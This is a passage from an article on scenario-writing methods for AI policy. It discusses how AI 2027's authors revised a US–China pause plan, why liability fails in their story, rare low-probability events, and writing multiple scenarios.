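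They also describe how the method changed their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could fully replace human programmers. While writing, they realised that neither country would have a good way to check on the other, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they recommended governments do now.

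Their example of a policy that fails is legal liability for AI developers, because the threat of lawsuits hardly affects OpenBrain's choice between racing and slowing down in AI 2027. They concede that liability might work well against other dangers, such as criminals misusing a model. This limits the test, since a policy can fail simply because the author chose a story about a different danger.

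The equilibrium question would probably have exposed the error about video-game companions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenarios, since the companions cost the companies more than they were likely to bring in. It might also have exposed the error about OpenBrain's long lead, since rivals with money and a strong reason to catch up would try to buy the same computing power. It would have helped less with the propaganda forecast, because it takes an actor's interests as given and the companies' political behaviour changed.

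A reader of the post raised a similar objection about President Trump, arguing that ego or whim seemed to drive his tariffs and chip policies more than national interest did. The reader concluded that nobody should assume governments act rationally unless they have done so consistently. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog accepts that a plan can reasonably depend on a president behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that he will probably behave as the plan requires.

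That is a fair answer for a plan that needs one particular decision, but it is less helpful when an actor might do any of several surprising things, each of them unlikely. Lifland points out that a scenario writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is 60%. He thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more such events.

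Turner and Kokotajlo recommend writing several scenarios with different starting points, partly because people tend to find a future more likely after describing it in detail. If a policy depends on Washington, at least one scenario could have the government reverse its position halfway through. For example, a safety agreement that relies on voluntary audits would need to remain in force through a year in which officials lose interest in it, and another in which they suddenly make the audits compulsory.
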